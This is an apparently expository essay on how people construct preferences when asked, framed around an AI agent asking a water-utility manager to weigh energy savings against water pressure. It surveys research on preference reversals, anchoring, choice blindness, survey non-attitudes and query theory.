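# Constructed preferences and the worth of a clarifying answer when the principal has no settled view

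## What does it mean to have no answer to a trade-off?

An AI system that works for a person or an organisation sometimes faces a choice that its instructions do not settle. It can ask, which helps if the person already has a preference to report. But since the 1970s, decision researchers have argued that people facing unfamiliar choices often have no preference yet. They form one while they answer, and the way the question is asked affects which one they form.

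A water utility might tell an AI agent to cut the energy cost of its pumping schedule. The pumps lift water into tanks, which feed the homes below. The agent finds that it can save money by running the pumps less when electricity is expensive, but on some nights this lowers the tank levels and reduces water pressure in the highest homes. Nobody mentioned pressure when they set the task, so the agent asks the manager whether the saving or the pressure matters more. The manager has never weighed the two.

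The utility here is the *principal*, the person or body an AI system acts for, and the manager answers on its behalf. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's account of how it wants its model Claude to behave, uses the term for Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. The manager faces a *trade-off*, a choice in which more of one valued thing means less of another. The agent has asked a *clarifying question*, which an AI puts to its principal before acting to learn what the principal wants. The question has the same form as those in *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how clarifying questions affect people's dealings with language models. Each question in the study asks for a preference that the scenario left open and offers two options, each with a benefit and a downside, neither of them correct.

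*Elicitation* is any procedure for getting a person to state a preference, such as asking them to choose between two plans, name a price, or give a rating. Every elicitation has a *frame*, which is the wording, order and reference point used to present the choice. "Is the saving worth some nights of weak pressure?" and "Is steady pressure worth the extra cost?" concern the same two plans, but the first question takes today's schedule as the starting point, while the second takes the cheaper plan as already in place.

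A *retrieved preference* is one the manager held before the question came and recalls when answering. A *constructed preference* is one the manager forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Either kind of answer is good if it matches the manager's *considered view*, which is what the manager would hold after informed reflection, if reflection leads to one view. A manager can retrieve a rule made in haste years ago that reflection would overturn, or construct in ten seconds a preference that a week of thought would have confirmed.

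### Four reasons why the answer is missing

The agent can tell only that it does not know how the manager ranks money against pressure, and its ignorance can have at least four different causes.

1. *Unstated view.* The manager has a view on this trade-off and did not state it.
2. *Missing fact.* The manager lacks a fact and would know what to prefer once told.
3. *Unapplied values.* The manager has general values but has not applied them to this case.
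4. *Unranked options.* The manager has values that leave the two plans unranked.

The manager may well reply "pressure" in all four situations, but how much the agent learns from that reply depends on the situation.

Suppose that after complaints from the hill two winters ago, the manager decided the utility would pay to keep the pressure up, but forgot to tell the agent. The manager has an unstated view, so asking works well. The manager recalls the decision, the exchange takes half a minute, and a differently worded question would have brought the same reply. The agent can also apply the answer to next month's schedule, because it reflects a standing policy. According to *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026), designers of AI agents typically assume that every user is like this manager, an "expert user" who has well-formed preferences and can state them in full when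 pressed.

Now suppose the manager would accept weak showers on the hill but not dry taps, and does not know which the plan would cause. If the agent asks whether pressure or money matters more, the manager has to guess how far the pressure would drop. "Pressure" then means something like "pressure, if this is as bad as I fear". An agent that reads the reply as a general ranking of pressure above money may reject a saving that the manager would happily have taken. The manager needs to know the size of the drop before making the value judgement the agent asked for. If the agent has already calculated how far the pressure would fall and for how long, it can tell the manager before asking. If nobody knows, somebody has to measure it.

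Saracay and colleagues describe the same difficulty in shopping. Someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread, cannot answer a question about it. They borrow a scheme from information economics to sort product features by what a person needs in order to form a preference. A person only needs to be asked about *search features*, such as price, but needs to see examples of *experience features* and to have *credence features*, such as the choice between two little-known fabrics, explained. The sorting also depends on the person, since a mountain guide can immediately answer a question about lug depth that baffles a beginner. Similarly, the utility's manager might need no briefing on tariffs but a long one on hydraulics.

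Unapplied values are harder to deal with. The manager has believed for years in being thrifty with customers' money and in treating districts alike. Those beliefs don't determine how much of one to give up for the other, and until tonight nobody has needed to decide. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) treat this as normal in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*. People cannot know what they want in every possible situation, they say, so they have to build specific preferences out of more basic values. Slovic's 1995 review article, *The Construction of Preference*, applies the idea to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He argues that people facing such choices have no "master list" from which to read off a preference.

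A manager who gets the agent's question between two meetings will put an answer together from whatever comes to mind first, choosing pressure if that is fairness and the saving if it is last month's budget. The reply reflects things the manager cares about, so it is more than noise, but it is not a policy. A week later, if the question were framed differently, the same manager could give the opposite reply without having changed their mind about anything. More facts about the pumps would not fix this. The manager has yet to think the trade-off through, for example by comparing the case with earlier decisions or working out what fairness demands when the same few streets are worse off every time.

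The manager's case only partly fits the category of experience features, where people know what they like once they see it. In Saracay and colleagues' model, the user has a target item from the start, and the preferred value of each feature is whatever value the target has. The conversation affects how many of those values the user becomes aware of but cannot change them, so there is only one set of preferences the user can end up constructing. (Preferences in the model also stay fixed once formed, which Saracay and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.) The manager has no target schedule, not even a hidden one, and different conversations might lead to different preferences.

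The remaining case is unranked options. Suppose the manager now has all the facts, has taken a week to decide, and still finds neither plan better than the other. This is different from finding them equal. If the agent improves the cheaper plan so that it saves slightly more, with the same pressure as before, a manager who had judged the two plans exactly equal should now take the cheaper one, so a manager who is still stuck had not judged them equal. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suggested in 1991 that a person's ordering of options may be only partial, because people pursue many goals that have no common measure.

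In that situation the manager has no considered view for the reply to match, but will probably pick one of the two options anyway because the question asks for one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) complains that the people who collect data for aligning AI systems with human values generally make respondents state a preference between two alternatives and do not accept "these cannot be compared" as a reply. Adding that reply as a third option would be only a limited fix. As *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out, it assumes that respondents can tell options with no common measure apart from options they are unsure about or find equally good. An observer cannot distinguish the three cases from choices alone either, because a person in any of them may pick either option.

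The agent also has trouble telling whether a manager has yet to apply their values to the options or has values that will never rank them. In either case, the manager can sincerely say "I don't know". More reflection may reveal which is true, though a manager with no ranking after a week might still reach one after a month. The causes can also occur together, as when a manager learns a missing fact and then finds that their values still do not rank the options.

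The question "which matters more?" is therefore less useful in each successive case. If the principal has an unstated view, the answer reveals a preference they already had. If they lack a fact, the answer mixes a preference with a guess, which the agent can fix by supplying the fact. If they haven't applied their values to the trade-off, they quickly construct a preference that depends partly on the asking. If they have no ranking of the options, they pick one without ranking it above the others.

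### The assumption of a complete ranking

Much of social science, and much work on AI assistants, proceeds as if people always had an answer. The *Preface* (2006) to the book *The Construction of Preference* describes the prevailing view that people have preferences and consult a kind of internal menu when they choose an ice cream or a political candidate. *Knowing What You Want* (2011), a chapter that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein first published in 1980, calls it an article of faith among students of value that people hold reasonably well-defined opinions and that careful questioning can bring them out. On this view, asking people about their preferences reveals them without changing them.

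Economists make the picture precise with two conditions, which Slovic states as follows. A person's preferences are *complete* if, for any two options x and y, the person prefers x to y, prefers y to x, or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive* if someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A manager who met both conditions could rank every possible pumping schedule from best to worst, with ties allowed, and answering a question from the agent would reveal part of that ranking.

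AI researchers have largely adopted this. In *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark for personalised reasoning, each user has a preference profile for each problem. The profile may differ from one problem to the next, but it counts as "unobserved" rather than unformed, and the model has to discover it by asking. The prompts in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) refer to the user's "true profile", an unknown subset of a list of candidate preferences, and call for a question that reduces uncertainty about which ones the user has. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly criticises current methods of training language models for treating people's preferences as static and as if everyone's were alike. These simplifications are reasonable for a system that has to rank possible questions by usefulness, but they leave out two of the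 four causes. Someone with a complete ranking of fully described schedules may have failed to mention it, or may not know which schedule is being offered, but cannot have unapplied values or unranked options.

The assumption that a ranking exists before the question can be tested, because equivalent ways of asking must then bring out the same ranking. Slovic splits this into two requirements. *Description invariance* means that the preference does not depend on how someone describes the options, and *procedure invariance* means that it does not depend on the method used to elicit it. He illustrates procedure invariance with weighing. One can put two objects on opposite sides of a pan balance and see which side goes down, or put each in turn on a sliding scale and compare the readings. Both methods always give the same order.

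The agent could measure the manager's preference in two ways as well. Call the present schedule K, and call the cheaper plan C(s), where s is the yearly saving. The agent can ask for a straight choice between K and C(s). Or it can ask the manager to name the saving m at which the weaker pressure would be just acceptable, so that C(m) and K come out equal. Assume only that, with the pressure unchanged, the manager likes a larger saving better than a smaller one. Procedure invariance then requires, with ≻ for "is preferred to" and ~ for "is equal to":

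C(s) ≻ K exactly when s > m.

Suppose the manager turns down the cheaper plan in the straight choice, but later names an m smaller than the saving s that the plan would have brought. These replies form a circle, with K ≻ C(s), C(s) ≻ C(m) because s is larger than m, and C(m) ~ K. Either the manager's preferences are circular, or at least one of the two questions did not measure the preference it was meant to measure. Slovic sets out the same reasoning for gambles and the cash prices people put on them, and experimenters have repeatedly found people giving such conflicting replies.

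How much a conflict of this kind should worry the agent depends on what one thinks a preference is. Slovic opens his article with a baseball joke about three umpires, which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used for the same purpose in 1990. The first umpire calls the pitches as he sees them. On this view, values exist, as body temperature does, and people report them with some error, so the agent could ask twice and average the answers. The second calls them as they are. On this view, people know their values as they know the multiplication table, and conflicts should rarely arise. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." If he is right, the straight choice and the named saving each helped to create the preference they seemed to record, and an average of the two has no obvious meaning.

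Even if all this is true of actual people, a defender of the assumption could hold that a rational manager *ought* to have a complete ranking, and that unranked options are a fault that more thought should remove. Economists classically define rationality by completeness and transitivity, but Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that people can violate these conditions without ending up worse off. Their judgements of their own welfare can have gaps, and they can protect themselves by keeping to the status quo unless something unambiguously better comes along. For the manager, this would mean running the present schedule until the agent finds one that saves money and keeps the pressure up. *Choices without preferences*, a paper in *Psychological Review*, goes further and rejects completeness both as a norm and as a description of how people think.

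The earlier example of the slightly improved plan is a version of a well-known argument against completeness, the *argument from small improvement*. If K and C(s) were equal, anything better than C(s) would have to be better than K. The manager denies that the improved plan is better than K, so K and C(s) are not equal, and since neither is better, they are unranked. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, objects that this reasoning assumes transitivity. Someone who starts from completeness can conclude instead that transitivity fails, so the argument counts against completeness only if one already has a reason to trust transitivity more. This objection seems logically right, but it does not rescue the standard picture, which needs both completeness and transitivity. If the manager still refuses the improved plan after proper reflection, then at least one of them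 fails, and there is no single scale of value for the agent's question to uncover.

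## What shows that people build preferences when they are asked?

Around 1970, psychologists looked in the laboratory for conflicts like the one between the manager's direct choice and the saving the manager named. They used gambles because a person can read the odds and payoffs on the page, so a missing fact can't explain why someone changes their mind about a bet.

### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

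Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, put bets together in pairs. Both bets in a pair had nearly the same expected value, meaning the average payoff over many plays. The *P bet* offered a high probability of a modest win, and the *$ bet* offered a smaller chance of a large one. In one pair they were:

- P bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Expected value: 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95.
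- $ bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Expected value: 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94.

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose which bet of each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one, if they owned it. Of the 173 students, 127 asked more for the $ ticket in every pair where they had chosen the P bet, although a student who would rather play the P bet should want more money for the P ticket. The opposite mismatch, choosing the $ bet and pricing the P bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never produced it.

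On average, the students priced P bets 7 cents below expected value and $ bets $3.56 above it. A student who erred by those amounts on the pair above would ask $3.88 for the P ticket and $7.50 for the $ ticket. Suppose this student would still rather play the P bet. An experimenter can then sell them the $ ticket for $7.50, swap it for the P ticket, and buy the P ticket back for $3.88. The student now has no ticket and $3.62 less, nobody has played a bet, and the experimenter can start again. Economists call such a person a *money pump*.

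The students had also marked how strongly they preferred each chosen bet, on a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). The average was 2.94, and their preferences were just as strong in the pairs where their prices later contradicted their choice. This makes it harder to dismiss the mismatch as the result of students hardly caring which bet they chose.

Carelessness is a more serious rival explanation, and Lichtenstein and Slovic tested it with some algebra. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the P bet, r the probability of a slip in choosing, and s the probability of a slip in pricing. A student can choose the P bet and price the $ bet higher in two ways: by truly preferring P and slipping on the price, or by truly preferring $ and slipping on the choice. So

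Pr(choose P, price $ higher) = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s).

The other three combinations have similar formulas. Write a for the share of replies that favoured the P bet both times, d for the share that favoured the $ bet both times, b for P chosen but $ priced higher, and c for $ chosen but P priced higher. The slips then cancel out, leaving

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

In the first experiment a was 0.085, b was 0.425, c was 0.031 and d was 0.459, which makes the right-hand side about 0.29. No value of p fits, because p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is one half. Even at that value, the closest the model can get, slips would produce both mismatches equally often, whereas the students produced one in 42.5% of replies and the other in 3.1%.

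The effect shrank when 66 other students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would sell it for, because buyers overprice $ bets less than sellers do. The predicted mismatch still made up 27% of replies, and its opposite 13%. In a third experiment, 14 men played for real money on a roulette wheel, with winnings of up to $8. They went through all the choices and prices three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier replies before the final, binding round. The predicted mismatch still occurred in 32% of replies and its opposite in 5%.

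The experimenter afterwards interviewed eleven of these men and tried to persuade them to change their inconsistent replies. Six changed a reply after a little persuasion, three did so only after seeing how the money pump would take their money, and two refused. One participant admitted the inconsistency but kept his replies, explaining that choosing and pricing were "two different models".

Slovic also describes a 1973 repetition on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with chips worth 25 cents each. In one pair of bets, the first offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The second offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average. Of the people who chose the first, safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the second.

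### Attempts to make the reversals go away

Economists had reason to dislike this result, because their theories explain prices and choices by the same underlying preferences. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott ran their own experiments, which they described as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen possible flaws, including that participants might have behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. Grether and Plott raised the incentives, controlled for income and for the order of the tasks, let people say they were indifferent, checked whether people set prices as if they were haggling, and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, the reversals persisted.

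Stronger incentives did not eliminate preference reversals. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the payoffs in 1982 and still found a substantial share of reversals. In the same year, Reilly put the money on a desk in front of the participants and increased the possible losses, which lowered the rate of reversals somewhat.

Markets did more to reduce preference reversals. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, ran matched market and non-market experiments to separate the effects of incentives, repetition and feedback. Slovic writes that experimenters eradicated reversals in markets of this kind, while Collins and James (2015) say more cautiously that the incidence fell. The reduction took repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Traders who lose money on every contradictory price soon stop naming such prices, but this doesn't show whether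 they had a preference all along and learned to price it or built a consistent one under pressure. It also gives little reason to expect consistency from a manager who answers a question once and gets no feedback.

In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman took people's replies as given and tested whether the reversals came from circular preferences or from faulty measurement. They added a third option, a fixed sum of money, X, that lay between a person's prices for the two bets. Suppose someone chose the P bet over the $ bet, but priced the $ bet above X and the P bet below it. If they also choose the $ bet over X, and X over the P bet, their choices are circular. If they choose X over the $ bet, they have overpriced that bet, because they priced it above X. Slovic reports that only 10% of the reversals involved circular choices, and that the main source was overpricing of the $ bet, which accounted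 for nearly two thirds.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, raise a subtler version of the worry about noise. People who face the same gamble several times often accept it on one occasion and refuse it on another, as Mosteller and Nogee found in 1951. This variability may differ between the two bets, but the algebra of 1971 assumed that it was the same. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine 100 people who choose each bet over the other half the time and value both at the same sum, but whose choices vary more for the $ bet. When offered a slightly larger sum for certain, each person picks the $ bet over that sum with probability 0.27 and the P bet with probability 0.07. A circle in the usual direction ($ over the sum, the sum over P, P over $) then has a probability of 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5, so 12 or 13 people will show it. The reverse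 circle has a probability of 0.07 × 0.73 × 0.5, so two or three will. An experimenter would therefore see more circles in the usual direction even though none of these people has circular preferences.

Loomes and Pogrebna addressed this by asking repeatedly. In the first of two experiments, 101 participants made choices about a 30% chance of £40 (the $ bet) and a 70% chance of £15 (the P bet). They chose between each bet and nine sure sums from £4 to £12, four times per sum, and between the two bets eight times. The sure sum that a person chose over a bet half the time was taken as the bet's value to that person, so it could be inferred without asking for a price. When choosing between the two bets, participants took the P bet just over 83% of the time. The median inferred value was a little over £9 for the P bet and £7 for the $ bet, so the typical choice agreed with the typical value. Across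 the two experiments, reversals largely disappeared when values were inferred this way. They were common again when the same people had to name a price, even though the rules made it in their interest to answer honestly.

People's choices are fairly consistent with each other, and so are the prices they give, but the choices conflict with the prices. This is a problem for the view that a single ranking lies behind both. It is also a problem for the view that people invent their preferences afresh each time, since such preferences would be unlikely to stay so regular over dozens of separated choices. Someone could hold that choices show what people really want and prices distort it.

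Slovic rejects that reading. He notes that calling a price too high only means that it is higher than the person's choices imply, and nothing in the data shows that choice is the true measure. In 1995 he concluded that the research best fits Tversky and Thaler's third umpire, who says pitches are nothing until he calls them. The reversals alone seem to me to support the weaker claim that the method of asking helps determine the answer. Showing that people had little to report beforehand would require changing their answers with something that has no bearing on value.

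### Prices that start from an arbitrary number

In six experiments reported in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) had people consider an arbitrary number, in some cases taken from their Social Security number, before saying what a product or a simple experience was worth to them. The number strongly influenced their first valuation, but in later valuations they adjusted sensibly for obvious differences in quality or quantity.

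An invented example shows how the two findings fit together. One shopper has the number 12 in mind and another has 84. The first offers $10 for an ordinary wine and $15 for a better one, while the second offers $30 and $45. Both offer more for the better wine, so someone who watched only one of them would think that shopper had a clear idea of what wine is worth. Comparing the two shows that the number set the general level of their offers.

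Ariely and colleagues claim that people are not treating the number as useful information, that experience with a product does not weaken the effect, and that market forces need not weaken it either. They also found the effect when people were not naming cash prices. The products were familiar, so the result is not limited to unusual choices. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a follow-up from the same group, questions whether people always know if a familiar activity is pleasant or unpleasant. MIT Media Lab's *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics* calls the underlying idea "imprinting", meaning that a preference is malleable until the person makes a first decision and largely fixed afterwards.

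Experiments on pain also suggest that people build preferences when they are asked. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) reports that people with a fixed amount of cash consistently pay more to avoid the worse of two pains, but that what they pay to avoid a given pain depends heavily on the other pains presented and on how much money they have. Someone might pay 20p to avoid a pain in one part of the experiment and 40p to avoid the same pain a few minutes later.

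An arbitrary number probably does shift what people say they will pay, but by less than the first experiments suggested. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found only weak effects on what people would pay or accept for ordinary goods and lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated an experiment in which participants put a price on listening to annoying sounds, and found a considerably smaller effect than the original. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) pooled the available studies and found a moderate average effect.

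Even a moderate effect makes consistency a less reliable sign of a settled view. A manager who values ten nights of weak pressure at twice as much as five may have such a view, but could be equally consistent after starting from a figure that happened to appear in the agent's question. The experiments don't cast doubt on the order within a series, because people prefer more of a good thing to less without a Social Security number to prompt them.

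### Defending a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson and Lars Hall studied the question by changing what people believed they had chosen. In their original 2005 experiment, participants looked at pairs of photographs of women and picked the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

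In the great majority of these trials, participants did not notice the switch. They explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, sometimes by pointing to features that only this face had. One participant liked the earrings, though the woman they had chosen wore none. Johansson and Hall call the effect *choice blindness*. They found it again at a supermarket stand, where customers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and were then given the wrong one when asked to sample their favourite again. Customers detected no more than a third of the switches, and fewer than half even when the jams tasted as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

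Participants' later choices matter more than whether they noticed the swap, because a person can miss a swap and still go back to their old preference the next day. When participants saw the same pairs of faces a second time, they repeated their original choice in 93% of the ordinary trials but only 56% of the manipulated ones. They also rated the faces they had been led to believe they liked above the ones they had picked, both straight after explaining their choice and at the end of the session.

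This result supports an older claim whose evidence was flawed. Since the 1950s, psychologists had reported that people come to like an option more because they chose it. In the usual experiment, participants rated some objects, chose between two with similar ratings, and then rated everything again. Researchers dropped participants whose choice contradicted their first ratings (21% in Brehm's 1956 study). Chen pointed out in 2008 that this removes the people with a weak liking for the chosen object, so the average gap between the two objects grows even if choosing changes nobody's mind. Swapping the photographs avoids the problem, because the experimenter decides which face the participant seems to have chosen.

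In 2010, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan had people choose between two holiday destinations that they were told had flashed on a screen too briefly to read. The screen had shown only nonsense words, so the choices could not have reflected existing preferences. Afterwards, people gave a higher rating to the destination they believed they had picked, although their rating of the one they believed they had rejected did not fall.

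Johansson and colleagues also report the effect for gambles. Participants chose, for example, between a 45% chance of losing £100 and a certain loss of £50. They then reviewed their choices, some of which the experimenters had reversed, and said whether they wanted to keep them. Very few noticed the reversals. They were as satisfied with the reversed choices as with the real ones, and in a third round their choices shifted towards the reversals.

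The political version took place on the streets of Malmö and Lund in the last weeks before Sweden's 2010 general election. Voters marked which coalition they intended to support and how sure they were, then gave their opinions on 12 campaign issues, such as the petrol tax. While they wrote, the experimenter filled in a second set of answers that leaned the other way, then stuck them over the voter's own. Voters noticed only 20% of the altered answers, and often argued fluently for the position they had just opposed. Because they corrected too few answers, 91% of them ended up with a total score that favoured the rival coalition.

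The voters then marked their voting intention again. Ten per cent had switched from one coalition to the other, 22% had gone from firm support to undecided, and 3% had gone from undecided to a clear intention. Another 10% had become less sure. Counting the 12% who were undecided throughout, Johansson and colleagues conclude that more than half of the voters were open to persuasion, whereas polls suggested about a tenth. The more telling figure is the 32% who gave up the coalition they had firmly supported, because the experimenters had offered no arguments of their own and these voters had persuaded themselves.

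*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested moral opinions with a questionnaire that reversed the meaning of some statements after people had rated them. Many participants accepted the reversed position as their own and defended it.

How much of this is construction is debatable. A participant who suspects a swap may not want to accuse a friendly researcher of cheating. Voters who did spot a changed answer nearly always blamed themselves for misreading the question, which suggests that people trust a written record over their own memory. That would be reasonable, since written answers don't normally change. And if defending a face had fully replaced the old preference, participants would have repeated their original choice far less than 56% of the time, so some of that preference survived in many of them. The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson doubts that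 such effects last, and Johansson and colleagues themselves call their results "mere blips on the experimental radar".

### Opinions on laws that do not exist

Before any of these experiments, survey research had suggested that many people answer questions on which they have no opinion at all. Philip Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used interviews that asked the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. If people had gradually changed their minds, their answers should have matched less well over four years than over two, but they matched about equally well. Converse inferred that a minority held a firm opinion throughout, while the rest answered as if they were tossing a coin. He called their replies *non-attitudes*.

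Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed much of the instability in survey answers to vague questions, which get unstable answers even from people with steady opinions. Once he corrected for this kind of measurement error, the opinions looked far more stable. The dispute is hard to settle with real issues, because the researcher can never be certain that a given respondent has no opinion.

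Some people give opinions on issues they have almost certainly never heard of. Bishop and colleagues (1980), in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, asked people in the Cincinnati area about repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion, but the share fell sharply when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. Schuman and Presser (1980), in *Public Opinion and Public Ignorance*, asked about real bills so obscure that hardly anyone could have heard of them. Between a quarter and a third of respondents took a side when the question did not mention "don't know", but only about a tenth did when it was included as an option.

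So most of these replies depend on the respondent thinking that an opinion is expected. But not all the remaining replies are random. Schuman and Presser found that people guessed what a bill was about from its name. Many took the Monetary Control Bill to be a measure against inflation and answered accordingly. Such a reply expresses a real attitude, though towards a bill the respondent has imagined, so this report classes it as a constructed answer. Treating it as a non-attitude would discard evidence of the respondent's attitude to inflation, but treating it as a view on the actual bill would be a worse mistake.

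The format of a question also affects answers on subjects that everybody has thought about. Johansson and colleagues cite a study by Norbert Schwarz in which people said what was most important in their lives. When they picked from a long list, 61.5% chose preparing their children for life, but only 4.6% said anything similar when they answered in their own words. Some goals may be too obvious to mention unprompted, and a list can remind people of a view they already hold, so the gap does not show that most of the parents invented their concern on seeing the list.

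Evidence from hospital patients is harder to explain away. When patients reported how often they had a symptom on a scale that ended at "more than twice a month", their place on the scale suggested that they had it more often than other people, and they judged their general health to be worse. A scale with higher frequencies made them feel healthier but also led them to report that their symptoms bothered them more. The same change of scale moved two closely related judgements in opposite directions.

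### How close this comes to an unfamiliar trade-off

Most of the experiments described so far involved small stakes. The bets were worth a few dollars, and choosing the wrong jam or photograph had no lasting consequences. People may not bother to consult their preferences over such things. Higher payoffs did not remove the reversals between choosing and pricing, but they were high only by laboratory standards. The Swedish voters faced a choice with higher stakes, but left against right is among the most familiar choices in politics. The obscure bills were unfamiliar, but respondents had nothing to weigh because they did not know what the bills would do.

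One study that Slovic reviews involved no gambling. People chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, and also named the smallest immediate payment they would take for each. They chose the earlier payment 74% of the time and priced the later one higher 75% of the time. In more than half of the replies, people chose one payment but put a higher price on the other, so the effect does not depend on people's trouble with probabilities. The study still involved only modest sums of money.

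Irwin and colleagues (1993) had people compare an improvement in air quality with a better computer. Participants tended to favour the air when asked to choose between them, but tended to put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41% reversed their preference between the two tasks. Hardly anyone has had to consider this trade-off before.

The study most like the manager's case concerned road safety. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) described two programmes, one of which would save more lives at a higher cost per life saved. When people chose between them, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four figures missing and filled in a figure that made the programmes equally good. Someone who filled in a price below the safer programme's actual $55 million should reject it at $55 million, by the same reasoning that applies to the manager's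 named saving. On that basis, only 4% of those who filled in a figure would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

The gap between 67% and 4% is far too large to explain by inattention over trivial stakes, and the question was of a kind that public bodies have to answer. However, the respondents were not running a road programme, and their replies had no consequences. They also had no chance to reconsider after seeing that the two methods gave conflicting answers. When the interviewed gamblers had that chance, most changed at least one answer.

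## How does a person produce an answer that was not there before?

In the road-safety study, most people who chose between the two programmes favoured the one that saved more lives, but hardly anyone who filled in a missing figure gave an answer that favoured it. Both groups saw the same problem, so they must have done something different between reading the question and replying. Psychologists have three main accounts of what people do in that time. *Query theory* concerns which considerations a person remembers, and in what order. *Constraint satisfaction* concerns how much each consideration counts, which can change while the person deliberates. *Strategy choice* concerns the rule a person uses to turn the considerations into an answer.

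### Searching memory in order

Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan introduced query theory in 2007 to explain why people put a higher price on a coffee mug once they own it. In a typical experiment, some people receive a mug and name the lowest price at which they would sell it. Others choose between the mug and various sums of cash, to show how much they value it. Sellers usually want at least twice as much as choosers, although people in both groups go home with either a mug or money. The standard explanation is *loss aversion*, which means that losing something hurts more than gaining it pleases. Johnson, Häubl and Keinan suggested that sellers and choosers search their memories in different orders.

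Weber and Johnson describe how such a search works in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*. The person breaks the question into smaller queries, usually without noticing, and searches memory to answer them one at a time. They finish looking for good points before they start on bad points, or the reverse, depending on the task. Someone choosing one of three CDs starts with what they like about each, while someone rejecting one starts with the faults. A homeowner setting a price thinks of the house's attractions before its drawbacks, and a buyer may do the opposite.

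The order matters because remembering some things makes it temporarily harder to remember competing ones, which memory researchers call *interference*. Weber and Johnson give the example of someone who has just moved house and has almost recalled their new telephone number when another person reads out the old one. Hearing the old number stops them from recalling the new one. Similarly, a seller who has just listed the mug's attractions has trouble thinking of reasons to prefer the cash, and so judges the mug mostly by its attractions.

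Johnson, Häubl and Keinan asked people to list their thoughts while valuing a mug. Sellers and choosers had different thoughts in a different order, and these predicted their valuations. People might, however, settle on a price first and then list thoughts that justify it, so the experiment that controlled the order is more convincing. When sellers and choosers considered the reasons for and against having the mug in the reverse of their usual order, the gap between their prices disappeared. Changing the order also produced a similar gap among people who did not own a mug.

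Later studies found a smaller effect. Composto, Duncan and colleagues (2025) combined results from 27 papers in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*. Framing a decision differently shifted people's average choices by 0.92 standard deviations, but by only 0.39 when researchers also manipulated the order of the queries. So the order seems to explain a good part of the framing effect, but not all of it. Two of the four authors, Johnson and Weber, developed the theory, though they report the remaining effect plainly.

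Time also affects interference. Weber and Johnson describe experiments in which Stephen Hoch had people list reasons for and against buying a product. People found more reasons for whichever side they considered first. Those who began with reasons for buying were also more likely to predict that they would buy, even though everyone had considered both sides. When Hoch separated the listing of reasons from the prediction in time, the interference vanished and the side they had considered second had more influence. This suggests that a quick answer and a delayed one can differ even if the person has listed the same reasons.

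What a person has just seen can also affect their answer. In a 2002 experiment by Naomi Mandel and Eric Johnson, an online shop showed some visitors a background of blue sky and clouds, which made them think of comfort. These visitors were more likely than others to choose a comfortable, expensive couch over a cheaper one. Arbitrary numbers may shift people's valuations in a similar way, by making it easier to recall considerations that fit the number. As another example of such *priming*, Weber and Johnson cite a report that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Later researchers failed to reproduce that result, but query theory does not depend on it.

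### The manager's answer, worked through twice

Suppose the utility's manager has never decided between saving money and maintaining water pressure but could, with enough time, think of six relevant facts. Three favour saving money: this year's budget is overspent, a leaking main needs replacing, and customers complained about the last price rise. The other three favour pressure: the hilltop residents wrote angry letters, their streets fared worst in the last reorganisation, and one elderly tenant could not use her shower.

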